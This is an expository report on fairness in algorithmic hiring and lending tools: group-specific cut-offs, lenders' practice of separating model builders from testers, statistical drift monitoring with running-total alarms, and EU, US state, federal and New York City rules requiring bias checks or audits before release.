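A developer who cannot retrain a model can adjust its outputs. This is called post-processing, and the usual method is to give each group its own cut-off score. The hiring tool might shortlist people from group A who score at least 52 and people from group B who score at least 50.

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied one such method in eight evaluations, in areas including criminal justice, consumer credit, farm loans, healthcare and education. Each evaluation used two or three models, for a total of 21 cases. Narla measured the gap between the highest and lowest rates of positive predictions across groups.

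| Gap before the adjustment | Cases | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 points | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 7 to 9 points | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Less than 5 points | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The method therefore seems to help when the gap is large and to do harm when there is little to correct. The evidence of harm is weak because it rests on four cases, and two of the three failures compared types of farm business rather than groups of people. Two of the eight evaluations also used the same data.

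The five failures among the large gaps were mostly measurement problems. Four came from datasets with tiny groups, including one dataset whose test set had only one Native American defendant. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the gap narrowed in all four. In the fifth case, Narla had set the cut-offs on the same records used to train the model, which had nearly memorised them. Those cut-offs widened the gap from 23.5 points to 36.3, while cut-offs set on other records narrowed it to 0.7.

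An adjustment can also equalise groups by treating everyone worse. One credit model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. A fairness adjustment brought the ratio to 0.97, but the share of borrowers predicted to default rose from under 4% to about 40% in all four groups, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted. Part of that rise came from a change in what the cut-offs were meant to optimise, and Narla did not separate its effect from that of the fairness correction. Anyone who adjusts a model should publish each group's rate as well as the ratio between them.

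The programmer cannot use this method for American employers. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests, or otherwise alter the results, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

### When a correction may itself be discrimination

The problem with separate cut-offs is easy to see, because two people with the same score can get different results. A model that takes race or sex as an input raises a similar problem. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology company, found that such a model would remove price gaps between equally creditworthy groups, but describes it as impermissible under American lending law. The model would also have lowered the approval rate for Black borrowers by three percentage points, so using race as an input does not always help the group that people expect.

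Lawyers disagree more about using group data only while building a model. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) cites the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who argues that using race to decide which other factors belong in an algorithm is not necessarily disparate treatment. The finished model might never receive anyone's race as an input. But people often read the law as prohibiting any decision-making that is conscious of protected groups, a view that *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) calls anti-classification. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) adds that the answer can differ between race, sex and age, and between fields such as employment and credit.

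The programmer's safest course is to train several versions without group data, then use that data only to measure the versions and choose among them. Every applicant then faces the same rule, regardless of group. She also chooses before anyone has applied, unlike the employer in the Supreme Court's promotion-exam case. A court could still see her choice as race-conscious, and the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion makes that risk harder to dismiss.

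### What American lenders do

Because of this legal worry, many lenders separate the people who build models from those who test them for discrimination. Black and colleagues describe the practice based on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists from dozens of organisations. American law has forbidden discrimination in lending for about 50 years, and these lenders probably have the longest record of testing algorithms for it.

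Every interviewee from an institution covered by the lending laws described a unit responsible for compliance. Many of these institutions first sort their models by risk and give more scrutiny to those closer to the customer. Models that approve loans or set prices get a full disparate impact analysis. Reviewers also check the inputs, and some institutions keep green, yellow and red lists showing which ones a model may use. Red inputs are banned, and yellow ones need further study.

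Under the separation, only the testers can see data on race and sex. One engineer said that builders at their firm were not allowed to see the results of a failed test, so when the testers told them to change the model, they had to guess how. Another engineer left a company partly because of this arrangement. One institution now gives builders an automatic tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's race. It limits how often they can run the tool because its lawyers feared that someone who ran it 150 times could work out the hidden information.

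Firms differed widely in how much performance they would give up for a less discriminatory model. Some accepted a loss of 1% to 2%, while others accepted none. One specialist had heard modellers argue that a difference of 0.000001 on a standard accuracy measure was meaningful. Two participants thought refusing small losses was inconsistent, because the same companies tolerated larger declines before retraining a model for ordinary business reasons.

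Fairness teams often had no power to enforce their advice. Business managers decided whether a less discriminatory model was worth its cost, and an executive could reject the team's advice and accept the legal risk. Teams therefore had to persuade colleagues informally. One lawyer described asking colleagues whether they would want their grandmothers to know what the company was doing.

Participants said that routine inspections by regulators drove this work more than private lawsuits did. A lawyer at one institution worried more about an unpleasant inspection than about being sued. One engineer said that firms tested for race and sex but had little interest in other protected characteristics, because regulators seemed satisfied with that. Some firms searched mainly to produce a document that would satisfy an inspector. The main federal regulator has since dropped disparate impact from its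 lending rules.

A few credible accounts are enough to show that managers can overrule a fairness team. These interviews cannot show how common this is, because the researchers found participants through their own contacts and referrals and interviewed nobody from smaller institutions. The study also did not measure whether gaps in lending became smaller.

The finding about inspections is plausible, but it is less well supported than the descriptions of daily work. People who prepare for inspections all the time may underestimate the effect of lawsuits they rarely see. The study also did not compare inspected lenders with similar uninspected ones. One participant did give the finding some support by saying that insurers, who faced no such requirement, did not regularly test for bias.

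### Who decides, and what they write down

The lenders' experience suggests giving the release decision to a named person who does not earn more when the product sells. In a company, the fairness team should be able to stop a release until someone more senior overrules it in writing. Managers would still make the final decision, but they could no longer ignore the team without leaving a record.

The programmer signs the decision herself. If she releases the tool against the panel's advice, every employer receives her reasons along with the panel's opinion.

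According to one of the people whom Black and colleagues interviewed, a lender's memo to justify a model with a disparate impact describes the model, its inputs, its performance and its test results. It also states whether the lender found any less discriminatory alternatives and, if it did not adopt them, why. The programmer's record should contain at least as much:

- the exact version, its cut-offs and the jobs for which employers may use it
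- the result for each group, with the number of people behind it
- every version she tried, its accuracy and its impact ratio
- the loss of accuracy she was willing to accept, and the date on which she set that limit
- who approved the release, who objected, and why
- the conditions of use, what will make her withdraw the tool, and the date of the next review

Outsiders can tell from the date whether she set the accuracy limit before seeing the results, and from the list of versions how far she searched. If she stopped when another $50 would probably have narrowed the gap by a point, they can infer that she valued that point at less than $50.

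### What to measure after release

A tool that is fair at release may not stay fair. *Emerging algorithmic bias* studied 1.74 million operations on American military veterans. The researchers trained models on data from 2013 to predict deaths, pneumonia and readmissions, then checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The gaps between groups changed over time, both in the original models and in those the researchers updated. When fairness was drifting, an update sometimes restored it and sometimes widened the gap. A model retrained for overall accuracy therefore still needs another fairness test.

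Selection rates are the easiest to track because they are available as soon as the tool has made its decisions. Error rates can take much longer. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) replayed the COMPAS records in order, as if monitoring the program in use. Nobody could count a false positive until a defendant had gone two years without reoffending. After that wait, the difference between Black and white defendants was clear in less than a month.

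The programmer can find errors sooner because her panel requires employers to reread at least 30 rejections for each vacancy. She should mix some shortlisted applications in with the rejections, so that whoever rereads them doesn't know what the tool decided. She should also record how often the tool cannot read a CV, how often recruiters overrule it for each group, and how many applicants ask for a human reader.

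Raman and colleagues consider deployers well placed to monitor a system because they are closest to the people it affects. An employer can see how its own recruiters use the shortlist, but it has too few applicants to detect a small gap between groups and cannot see whether other employers reject the same people. The programmer therefore needs contracts that require employers to keep asking applicants which group they belong to and to send her the counts for each group.

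### Telling a real change from chance

When checks are frequent, each one covers few people, so chance can hide a real change. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) measured the gap between groups in ten successive batches of 1,000 people from census data. The confidence intervals were between 7 and 11 percentage points wide, far too wide to detect a gap growing from 3 points to 5.

Suppose the programmer releases version 2 for customer service jobs, and it screens 2,000 people from each group every month. She expects a gap in selection rates of about 3 points, but chance alone can move a month's figure by about 2.4 points either way. If she reacted to every month above 4 points, she would get many false alarms. A threshold of 6.3 points would make them rare, but she would then take about seven months on average to notice a lasting rise in the gap to 5 points.

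A running-total alarm, known as CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), adds up small excesses from month to month. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, uses this form:

new total = old total + (measured gap − expected gap) − allowance, or zero if the result is negative

The allowance absorbs ordinary variation, and the alarm sounds when the total reaches a set level. With an expected gap of 3 points, an allowance of 1 and an alarm level of 3, six months might look like this:

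| Month | Measured gap | Change to the total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 5.0 | +1.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 4.5 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 5.5 | +1.5 | 3.5, alarm |

No single month reached 6.3 points, so the simpler rule would have missed the change. At these settings, the running total would catch a lasting rise to 5 points in about four months on average. If nothing changed, it would give a false alarm about once in 20 years. A lower alarm level would catch the rise sooner but give false alarms more often. *KAISEN* reports both the detection time and the time between false alarms because either figure alone can make a poor monitor look good. The programmer also needs a separate total for each kind of job, and another to detect gaps against group A.

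The panel has to approve the expected gap. If the tool starts with a gap of 12 points and the programmer enters 12 as normal, the monitor will not flag it. Narla instead measured every adjusted model against a fixed limit of 10 points from the first day of a simulated release. The monitor flagged nine of the 21 models within two steps, because the adjustment had never brought them under the limit. It flagged five more after a simulated deterioration. Narla had no data from a real product, so the test shows only how the monitor behaves.

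An alarm should be investigated, because the cause may be a fault in the data or one employer with an unusual vacancy. In medicine, *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* leaves open whether and when a change in fairness should lead a hospital to pause a tool. The programmer should decide this for her own product before release. She could give herself a week to rule out a data fault. If she cannot rule one out, she could switch the tool off for that kind of job until the panel has met.

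### Changes that send the tool back to review

Some changes call for a new check before any alarm sounds.

| Change | Example | What the programmer does first |
|---|---|---|
| New users | A hospital wants to use the tool to hire nurses | Runs a new fairness test, a silent run and a pilot for nursing jobs |
| New model | Her supplier replaces the language model | Repeats the paired and fairness tests, and keeps the old model in use until the new one passes |
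| New purpose | An employer wants to choose staff for promotion | Returns to the panel for a full ethical review before any testing |
| Wider reach | A tenth employer signs up | Shows the panel how often the same people face rejection everywhere |

Unchanged software can perform worse when its mix of users changes. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) simulated this by gradually feeding a model more images from groups it handled badly, including women aged 80 and over. The share of cancers the model caught fell below the acceptable range. An alarm based on a running total detected the fall quickly, though it gave a few false alarms at the start.

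A new purpose needs the most thorough review because the earlier approval may not apply at all. The panel considered whether software should help choose which applications a recruiter reads, but not whether it should influence the careers of employees whose work the employer has seen for years.

Model updates are the most frequent of these changes, and a developer may not think of them as new releases. Upstart tests for disparate impact before every update to its model. The programmer should test edits to her instructions in the same way, since Karvonen and Marks showed that such edits can create large gaps between groups. She should run a test if she adds a sentence about what makes a good candidate, for example, though she can correct a spelling mistake on the login page without review.

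## Laws and proposals that make review a condition of release

In December 2026 the programmer could sell her hiring tool almost anywhere in the EU or the United States without showing anyone a fairness test. New York City is a partial exception because employers there need a recent bias audit before they use such a tool. A developer in China might need an ethics review. Elsewhere, lawmakers who planned to require checks before release have mostly postponed them or settled for requiring that people be told a tool is in use.

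### What the EU will require

The AI Act puts most of the work on the provider. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the programmer will have to take these steps before she sells her tool in the EU:

1. Identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and keep doing so for as long as the tool is on the market.
2. Examine her training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and correct them.
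3. Write technical documentation, and design the tool so that it keeps records and a person can oversee it.
4. Carry out a conformity assessment of the tool.
5. Sign a declaration that the tool conforms, and enter it in an EU database.

She carries out the fourth step herself. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, outside assessors currently have a role in only one listed use, biometric systems such as face recognition. National authorities can ask for her documents and inspect the tool later, but nobody has to approve it first.

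A provider can therefore comply without anyone outside the company judging whether the tool should exist. Legislators made that judgement in advance for whole categories of system when they banned most emotion recognition at work and allowed CV screening under conditions. The Act also sets no maximum gap between groups. If two providers both found an impact ratio of 0.75, one might repair its tool while the other recorded why it considered the gap acceptable.

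Some users must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Recital 96* lists public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain other users such as banks and insurers. A city council that bought the hiring tool would have to describe who might be harmed and how it would handle complaints. A supermarket chain with ten times as many applicants would be exempt from this assessment. It would usually need a data protection impact assessment under older EU law, but that law does not specify that results be compared between groups.

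#### The delay and the arguments about it

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

The EU delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards that tell providers how to comply were late, as were the national authorities meant to oversee the work. It argued that applying the rules anyway would have raised costs too much. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready, but A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the final text sets fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the duties could begin before the standards are ready.

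The argument against the delay is that harm continues in the meantime. If the error rates from the programmer's trial held at a million applications a year, group B would lose about 33,000 places on shortlists over 16 months. Discrimination law still applies during that time, but applicants who cannot see the pattern will seldom use it. Companies that prepared for August 2026 also gain nothing over those that waited.

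There is a good case for delaying the conformity assessment, since providers can hardly certify that they meet a requirement nobody has spelled out. The case for delaying the bias check is much weaker. Providers can count how many suitable people a tool misses in each group without a European standard, and legislators could have kept the original date for that duty alone.

The amendment also exempts systems that reach the market before the new date, unless their design later changes significantly. If the programmer starts selling her tool in November 2027, she could go on selling the same version to new customers without meeting the high-risk rules. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. A company with a doubtful product therefore has a reason to release it early and avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make it fairer.

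#### Permission to look for bias

European data protection law generally forbids companies to process information about ethnic origin, religion or health, which makes it hard to test for discrimination on those grounds. This restriction does not cover sex or age. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use the restricted data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment extends this permission to companies that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI, but does not require them to test.

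A tester may use sensitive data to correct bias only if other data, including artificial data, would not work. She must protect the data, restrict access to it, and delete it once she has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Since invented pairs of CVs miss most disparate impact, the programmer would have a good argument for using real records.

Another condition bars anyone from passing the sensitive data to other parties, which may cause her more trouble. An employer could presumably send her the totals for each group, but not the individual records. The journalists who examined Amsterdam's Smart Check faced a similar limit. The rule protects applicants' privacy but makes independent checking harder.

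### Colorado's two laws

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in important decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. Developers and the companies using their systems would have had a duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The companies using the systems would also have had to run a risk management programme and carry out impact assessments.

The legislature postponed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 before any of this took effect. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, lists the duty of care, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the state attorney general among the provisions removed. EPIC considers them important protections.

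The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers important decisions made from 1 January 2027. The programmer would have to give each employer a description of the tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations, with instructions for human review. Employers would have to announce that they use the tool and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, explain in plain language what part it played. The applicant could then correct wrong information and ask for a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer would have to examine the underlying evidence and could not simply defer to the tool.

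These rights would help some people. At the friend's firm, the tool would reject 132 of 160 applicants, 22 of them suitable. If one in ten of those rejected asked for a review, someone would reread 13 applications and probably find about two of the 22. But nobody could tell from two cases that the tool had missed 14 suitable people in group B and eight in group A. Someone would have to compare the groups, which the new law does not require.

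It may even discourage testing in one respect, because the programmer must disclose limitations that she knows about and has less to disclose if she never compares the groups. State discrimination law, however, encourages testing. The new law confirms that she and the employer can each be liable under it according to their share of the fault, and neither can shift that liability to the other by contract.

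#### Why the legislature changed course

Businesses had objected to the breadth of the 2024 duties, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The new bill's sponsors presented it as a compromise. In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, they argued that people who lose a job or a home because of a decision made with automated technology "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision", and that companies could reasonably comply.

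In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also sued the state, arguing that its 2024 law violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. The US Justice Department moved to join the case. EPIC points out that the repeal removed many of the disputed provisions, so it may have ended some or all of the claims before a court could rule on them.

Because the 2024 law was never applied, nobody knows whether its assessments would have found much discrimination or mainly produced paperwork. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) considers the new law's rules on automated decisions broader than comparable state regulations.

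Only the attorney general can enforce it, and in most cases he must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation if a fix seems possible. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post.

The detailed rules were still in draft in October 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that companies needed at least 12 months after the final rules appeared. The attorney general's staff had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations." EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

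### Connecticut, California and Congress

Connecticut's new law also relies on disclosure. Governor Ned Lamont signed it in May 2026. He had threatened to veto an earlier version in 2025, according to Ogletree Deakins. Its requirements for hiring tools apply to systems that employers deploy from 1 October 2027. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, note that the law does not require risk assessments or mention algorithmic discrimination.

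Connecticut's law gives employers an incentive to test AI software. Epstein Becker Green's *Connecticut Joins Growing Number of States Regulating Workplace AI* explains that an employer cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by blaming the software, but a court may consider evidence that the employer tested for bias. Employers who worry about lawsuits would then have a reason to ask the programmer for her test results before they buy.

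California's rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day as Colorado's, apply only when a system substantially replaces human judgement. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), human involvement counts only if the reviewer understands the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the power to change the decision. If recruiters read only the hiring tool's shortlist, the tool would probably fall under the rules, because nobody would have reviewed the people it left out.

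A covered employer must generally let applicants opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person. An exception covers tools that only assess whether someone can do the job, if they work and do not unlawfully discriminate. An employer could hardly know whether the exception applies without testing the tool. California also requires businesses to do a risk assessment before they start using such technology for important decisions, although they write the assessment themselves.

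The most demanding American proposal is the AI Civil Rights Act, which Democrats reintroduced in Congress in December 2025. Government Executive's *Democrats bring back AI civil rights bill* (2025) reports that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce its oversight provisions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) has a section on evaluations before deployment. According to MeriTalk, the process would start with a preliminary evaluation. If that found harm plausible, an independent auditor would examine the system's design, training, testing and potential harms. Deployers would then check for harm every year.

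This two-stage process would suit the hiring tool, whose programmer would need the audit because a wrong rejection can keep someone from getting a job. A spelling checker would presumably need only the preliminary evaluation. That evaluation is the weak point of the process, since a developer who saw no plausible harm could avoid the audit. The Finnish healthcare teams likewise saw no plausible harm until someone asked.

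The bill has made little visible progress. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which follows selected bills, listed only one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images. Unless Congress passes the civil rights bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Governments as buyers and users

A government can require reviews of the systems it buys and uses, without regulating private companies. Since 2020, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before an automated decision system goes live. The answers place the system on one of four impact levels. From the second level up, other experts must review it, and on the top two levels a person must make the final decision. Departments must also test their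 data for unintended bias and publish the assessment.

The rules therefore become stricter as the stakes rise, and outsiders can read the result. But the department answers the questions about its own project, so an optimistic official could assign a system too low a level.

American agencies have similar duties under a 2025 memo from OMB, the White House budget office. An agency that uses "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect people, must test it before use, assess its impact, monitor it for harm, train staff and offer a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using such AI. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* describes an exemption for small, short pilots if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them and people are allowed to opt out where possible. The officer can also waive individual requirements.

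For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies in April what they had done, and the answers varied widely. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact systems in use, some of which help doctors review colonoscopies and breast examinations. It had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every system that fell short.

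NASA said its one high-impact system had proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed the independent review was incomplete. The State Department's inventory had no information about appeals for its two remaining systems. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither replied nor published an update. Homeland Security uses a high-impact app that identifies people by matching their photographs against a database.

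Other agencies exempted systems from the requirements by reclassifying them. The Department of Energy had listed two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as high-impact, then decided they were not. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These decisions may well have been right, since an office assistant that drafts emails affects few people's rights, but an agency can escape the duty by reclassifying its own system. The Federation of American Scientists argues that leaving so much to each agency makes consistent practice harder.

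FedScoop's survey shows that a deadline can lead some agencies to withdraw systems, an effect most voluntary guidelines have not been shown to have. The survey cannot show how well agencies tested their systems, because a completed inventory field could reflect months of careful work or a single afternoon's. The missing agencies had little excuse for being late, since agencies had been working on similar rules since March 2024, according to an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology who spoke to FedScoop.

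### Approval before sale, as for medicines

Some legal scholars want a regulator to decide whether a product can go on sale. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt proposed an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. It would sort algorithms by complexity and potential for harm, and keep the most dangerous off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2024), Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale proposed making developers prove that a high-risk system is accurate, does not discriminate or manipulate, and has a legitimate purpose.

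Malgieri and Pasquale propose putting the burden of proof on the people who have the evidence. The programmer would have to produce it before anyone applied, rather than after a rejected applicant sued. They also consider whether the system's purpose is acceptable, a question that conformity assessment leaves out.

Medicines are an imperfect model, though. A pill is the same in every pharmacy, but the hiring tool's results depend on each employer's instructions and cut-off, and a supplier may replace the language model inside it several times a year. An approval that covered every future version would be of little use, while a new trial for each update would delay fixes for known faults. Regulators of hiring software could copy the FDA, which has partly solved this problem for medical devices by letting makers agree in advance which changes they may make without returning for approval.

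Capacity is the harder problem. Microsoft alone lists nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in a year. An agency that licensed everything would either take years or approve most products with little scrutiny. An agency could manage a short list of uses in which mistakes are severe and people cannot protect themselves. The losses that Peltzman attributed to slow drug approval are a reason to keep that list short and to give the agency a deadline.

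#### Supervised test environments

The EU offers a milder form of contact with a regulator before release. In a regulatory sandbox, a developer agrees a plan with a national authority and tests a system under its supervision for a limited time. The tests can include real cases. Every EU country must have access to at least one sandbox by 2 August 2027. Developers who follow the authority's guidance in good faith do not face fines under the Act for what happens in the sandbox, but they remain liable for any damage.

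A sandbox would suit the programmer well because she could ask an official whether her plan for handling ethnic data was lawful before she collected any, instead of paying a lawyer for an uncertain answer. But entry is voluntary, and the developers who most need supervision are the least likely to apply.

#### Funders and app stores as gatekeepers

Funders can require ethical review without new legislation, as Stanford's AI institute does with its grants. Venture investors or public innovation funds could do the same, though the requirement would not apply to someone like the programmer, who built her tool without outside money.

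App stores reach many more small developers. Apple and Google already review apps, and they could require a fairness test for any app that ranks people for jobs, loans or housing. But an employer would probably buy a hiring tool through a website and a contract, so the programmer might never deal with a store. Apple and Google also sell their own AI products, so it would be hard to trust them if they rejected a competitor's app on ethical grounds. The most useful gatekeeper in her case is a large customer. If a few big employers or government departments refused to buy without test results, she would have to produce them for everyone.

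### What the checks cost a small developer

Estimates of the cost of complying with the AI Act varied widely before it passed. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that compliance for an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, warned the same year that a small firm could face costs of up to €400,000.

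Most of the difference comes from the quality management system that the Act requires providers to have, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. A study for the Commission estimated that a company with no such system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to run it. The think tank included the upper figure plus a year's running costs, while the Commission's headline figure left the system out. Both totals are forecasts based on a draft of the Act, not measured costs.

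The 2026 amendment addresses that item. Small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, may meet parts of the requirement in a simplified way and use a shorter form for their technical documents. Some of this relief extends to larger firms, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as having fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets. For most breaches by a high-risk provider, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and for a small company the lower of the two applies. If the programmer's turnover were €1 million, her maximum fine for such a breach would be €30,000.

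Colorado has published no comparable estimate, and Crenshaw complains that the state gave no figures for what its draft rules would cost businesses. The Chamber has an obvious interest in the matter, but the complaint is reasonable because without figures nobody can tell whether a cheaper rule would protect applicants equally well.

#### Exempting small companies

The simplest way to ease the burden on small companies is to exempt them. Colorado's 2024 law would have spared many AI users with fewer than 50 employees from its impact assessments, but its replacement has no size exemption. California's rules apply only to businesses that pass one of three thresholds: about $28 million in yearly revenue, personal information on 100,000 or more consumers or households, or more than half of their revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

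The number of employees is a bad measure of how much harm a company can do. The programmer has no staff, but her tool would evaluate a million applications a year. California's threshold of 100,000 people comes closer to measuring reach, although it counts the people whose data a business handles rather than the people the business makes decisions about.

#### Costs that grow with stakes and reach

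Scaling the duty to the stakes and the number of people affected would answer much of the objection. At the friend's firm, rereading all 160 applications costs $400. For the beta and the full release, the independent readings in the fairness test and the pilot cost $26,000, or 2.6 cents per application if there are a million applications. Reviewers, lawyers and her own time would add to the total, but even €400,000 would be 40 cents per application.

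High stakes are less of a problem when few people are affected. If a tool chose 50 patients a year for a scarce treatment, two doctors could read every case, which would cost more per patient but little in total.

The cost of starting remains a problem, because the programmer has to find $26,000 before her first sale, while an established competitor can pay the same sum out of last month's revenue. This will keep some good products from ever appearing, and strict rules could leave the market to a few large vendors, whose shared mistakes would affect the same applicants wherever they applied. Governments could reduce the cost by offering free places in sandboxes and publishing sets of test applications that independent recruiters have already judged. Fixed paperwork should also stay short, because a 200-page manual costs as much to write for 160 applicants as for a million.

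### The mechanisms compared

| Mechanism | Who must do what before release or use | Who checks | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties | Providers manage risks, examine data for bias and assess conformity | Usually the provider; authorities may inspect later | Start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU fundamental rights assessment | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers assess harm before first use | The user, who notifies an authority | Starts on 2 December 2027 |
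| Colorado, 2024 law | Developers and users take care to avoid discrimination; users assess impact | Attorney general | Never applied; the state repealed it in May 2026 |
| Colorado, 2026 law | Developers document the system; users give notice, then explain rejections and offer human review | Attorney general | Starts on 1 January 2027; rules in draft in October |
| Connecticut | Employers disclose their use of the system | Attorney general | Covers systems deployed from 1 October 2027 |
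| California | Businesses assess risk, give notice, and usually offer an opt-out or appeal | The business; state regulators may investigate | Rules on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027 |
| Canada | Federal departments complete and publish an impact assessment | The department, with expert review at higher levels | In force |
| US federal agencies | Agencies test high-impact AI and assess its impact | The agency, with an independent review | Deadline passed on 3 April 2026; compliance uneven |
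| AI Civil Rights Act | Companies evaluate harm and commission an audit if it is plausible | Independent auditor and Federal Trade Commission | A bill in Congress |
| Licensing | Developers prove that a system is safe and fair | A specialist regulator | An academic proposal |
| EU test environments | Developers who volunteer agree a test plan | National authority | Due in every country by 2 August 2027 |
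| Funders and app stores | Applicants pass a review to get money or a listing | Funder or store | Stanford does this for grants; fairness tests for app listings are only an idea |

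## Audits, inspections and lawsuits as means of enforcement

Most laws that require a check before release leave the check to the company that wants to sell or use the product. Outsiders can only find out whether the company did it properly by reading its results, inspecting its records or taking it to court. New York City has relied on published audits of hiring tools since July 2023. American bank regulators have inspected lenders for much longer, and job applicants have begun to sue the makers of hiring software.

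### New York City's published audits

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers from using an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days ahead, that it will use the tool and what the tool will assess. The notice has to explain how to ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

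The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest group's. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median instead. In one of the city's examples, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The ratio for women overall is 0.82, which looks tolerable, but the ratio for Asian women is 0.33, because only 3 of the 12 score above the median, compared with 12 of the 16 Hispanic men, the highest group. An employer could publish these results and keep using the tool, because the law sets no minimum ratio.

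The audit covers race and sex but not age or disability, and it doesn't have to count mistakes. An auditor of the hiring tool in its first trial would have reported 0.75 without learning that the tool missed 70% of the suitable people in group B.

#### What employers published

In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices, spending up to half an hour on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024), the study they worked on, counted 18 employers with an audit report and 13 with a notice. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had an audit report and 12 had a notice. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent by email. The sample also came mainly from firms that hire Cornell University graduates, and shops or warehouses may behave differently.

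In 2025, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analysed a larger collection in *Auditing the Audits*, using every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, but these included only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

Much of the difference between the two studies' results comes from what they counted. The first counted individual impact ratios, and only nine of 386 were below 0.8. The second counted audits and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. An audit can easily contain 20 ratios, and if 2.3% of ratios were low and were spread randomly across audits, about 38% of audits that size would contain at least one low ratio. The second study also included a year of later audits.

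Missing data makes all of these ratios less certain. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could move a group's selection rate:

lowest rate = selected / (applied + missing)

highest rate = (selected + missing) / (applied + missing)

A tool might select 200 of 1,000 people in group A and 180 of 1,000 in group B, a selection-rate ratio of 0.90, while another 300 applicants never stated their group. If all 300 belong to group B and the tool rejected them, that group's selection rate falls to 13.8% and the ratio to 0.69. If the tool selected them all, the ratio rises to 1.85. Under this kind of extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the missing people had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

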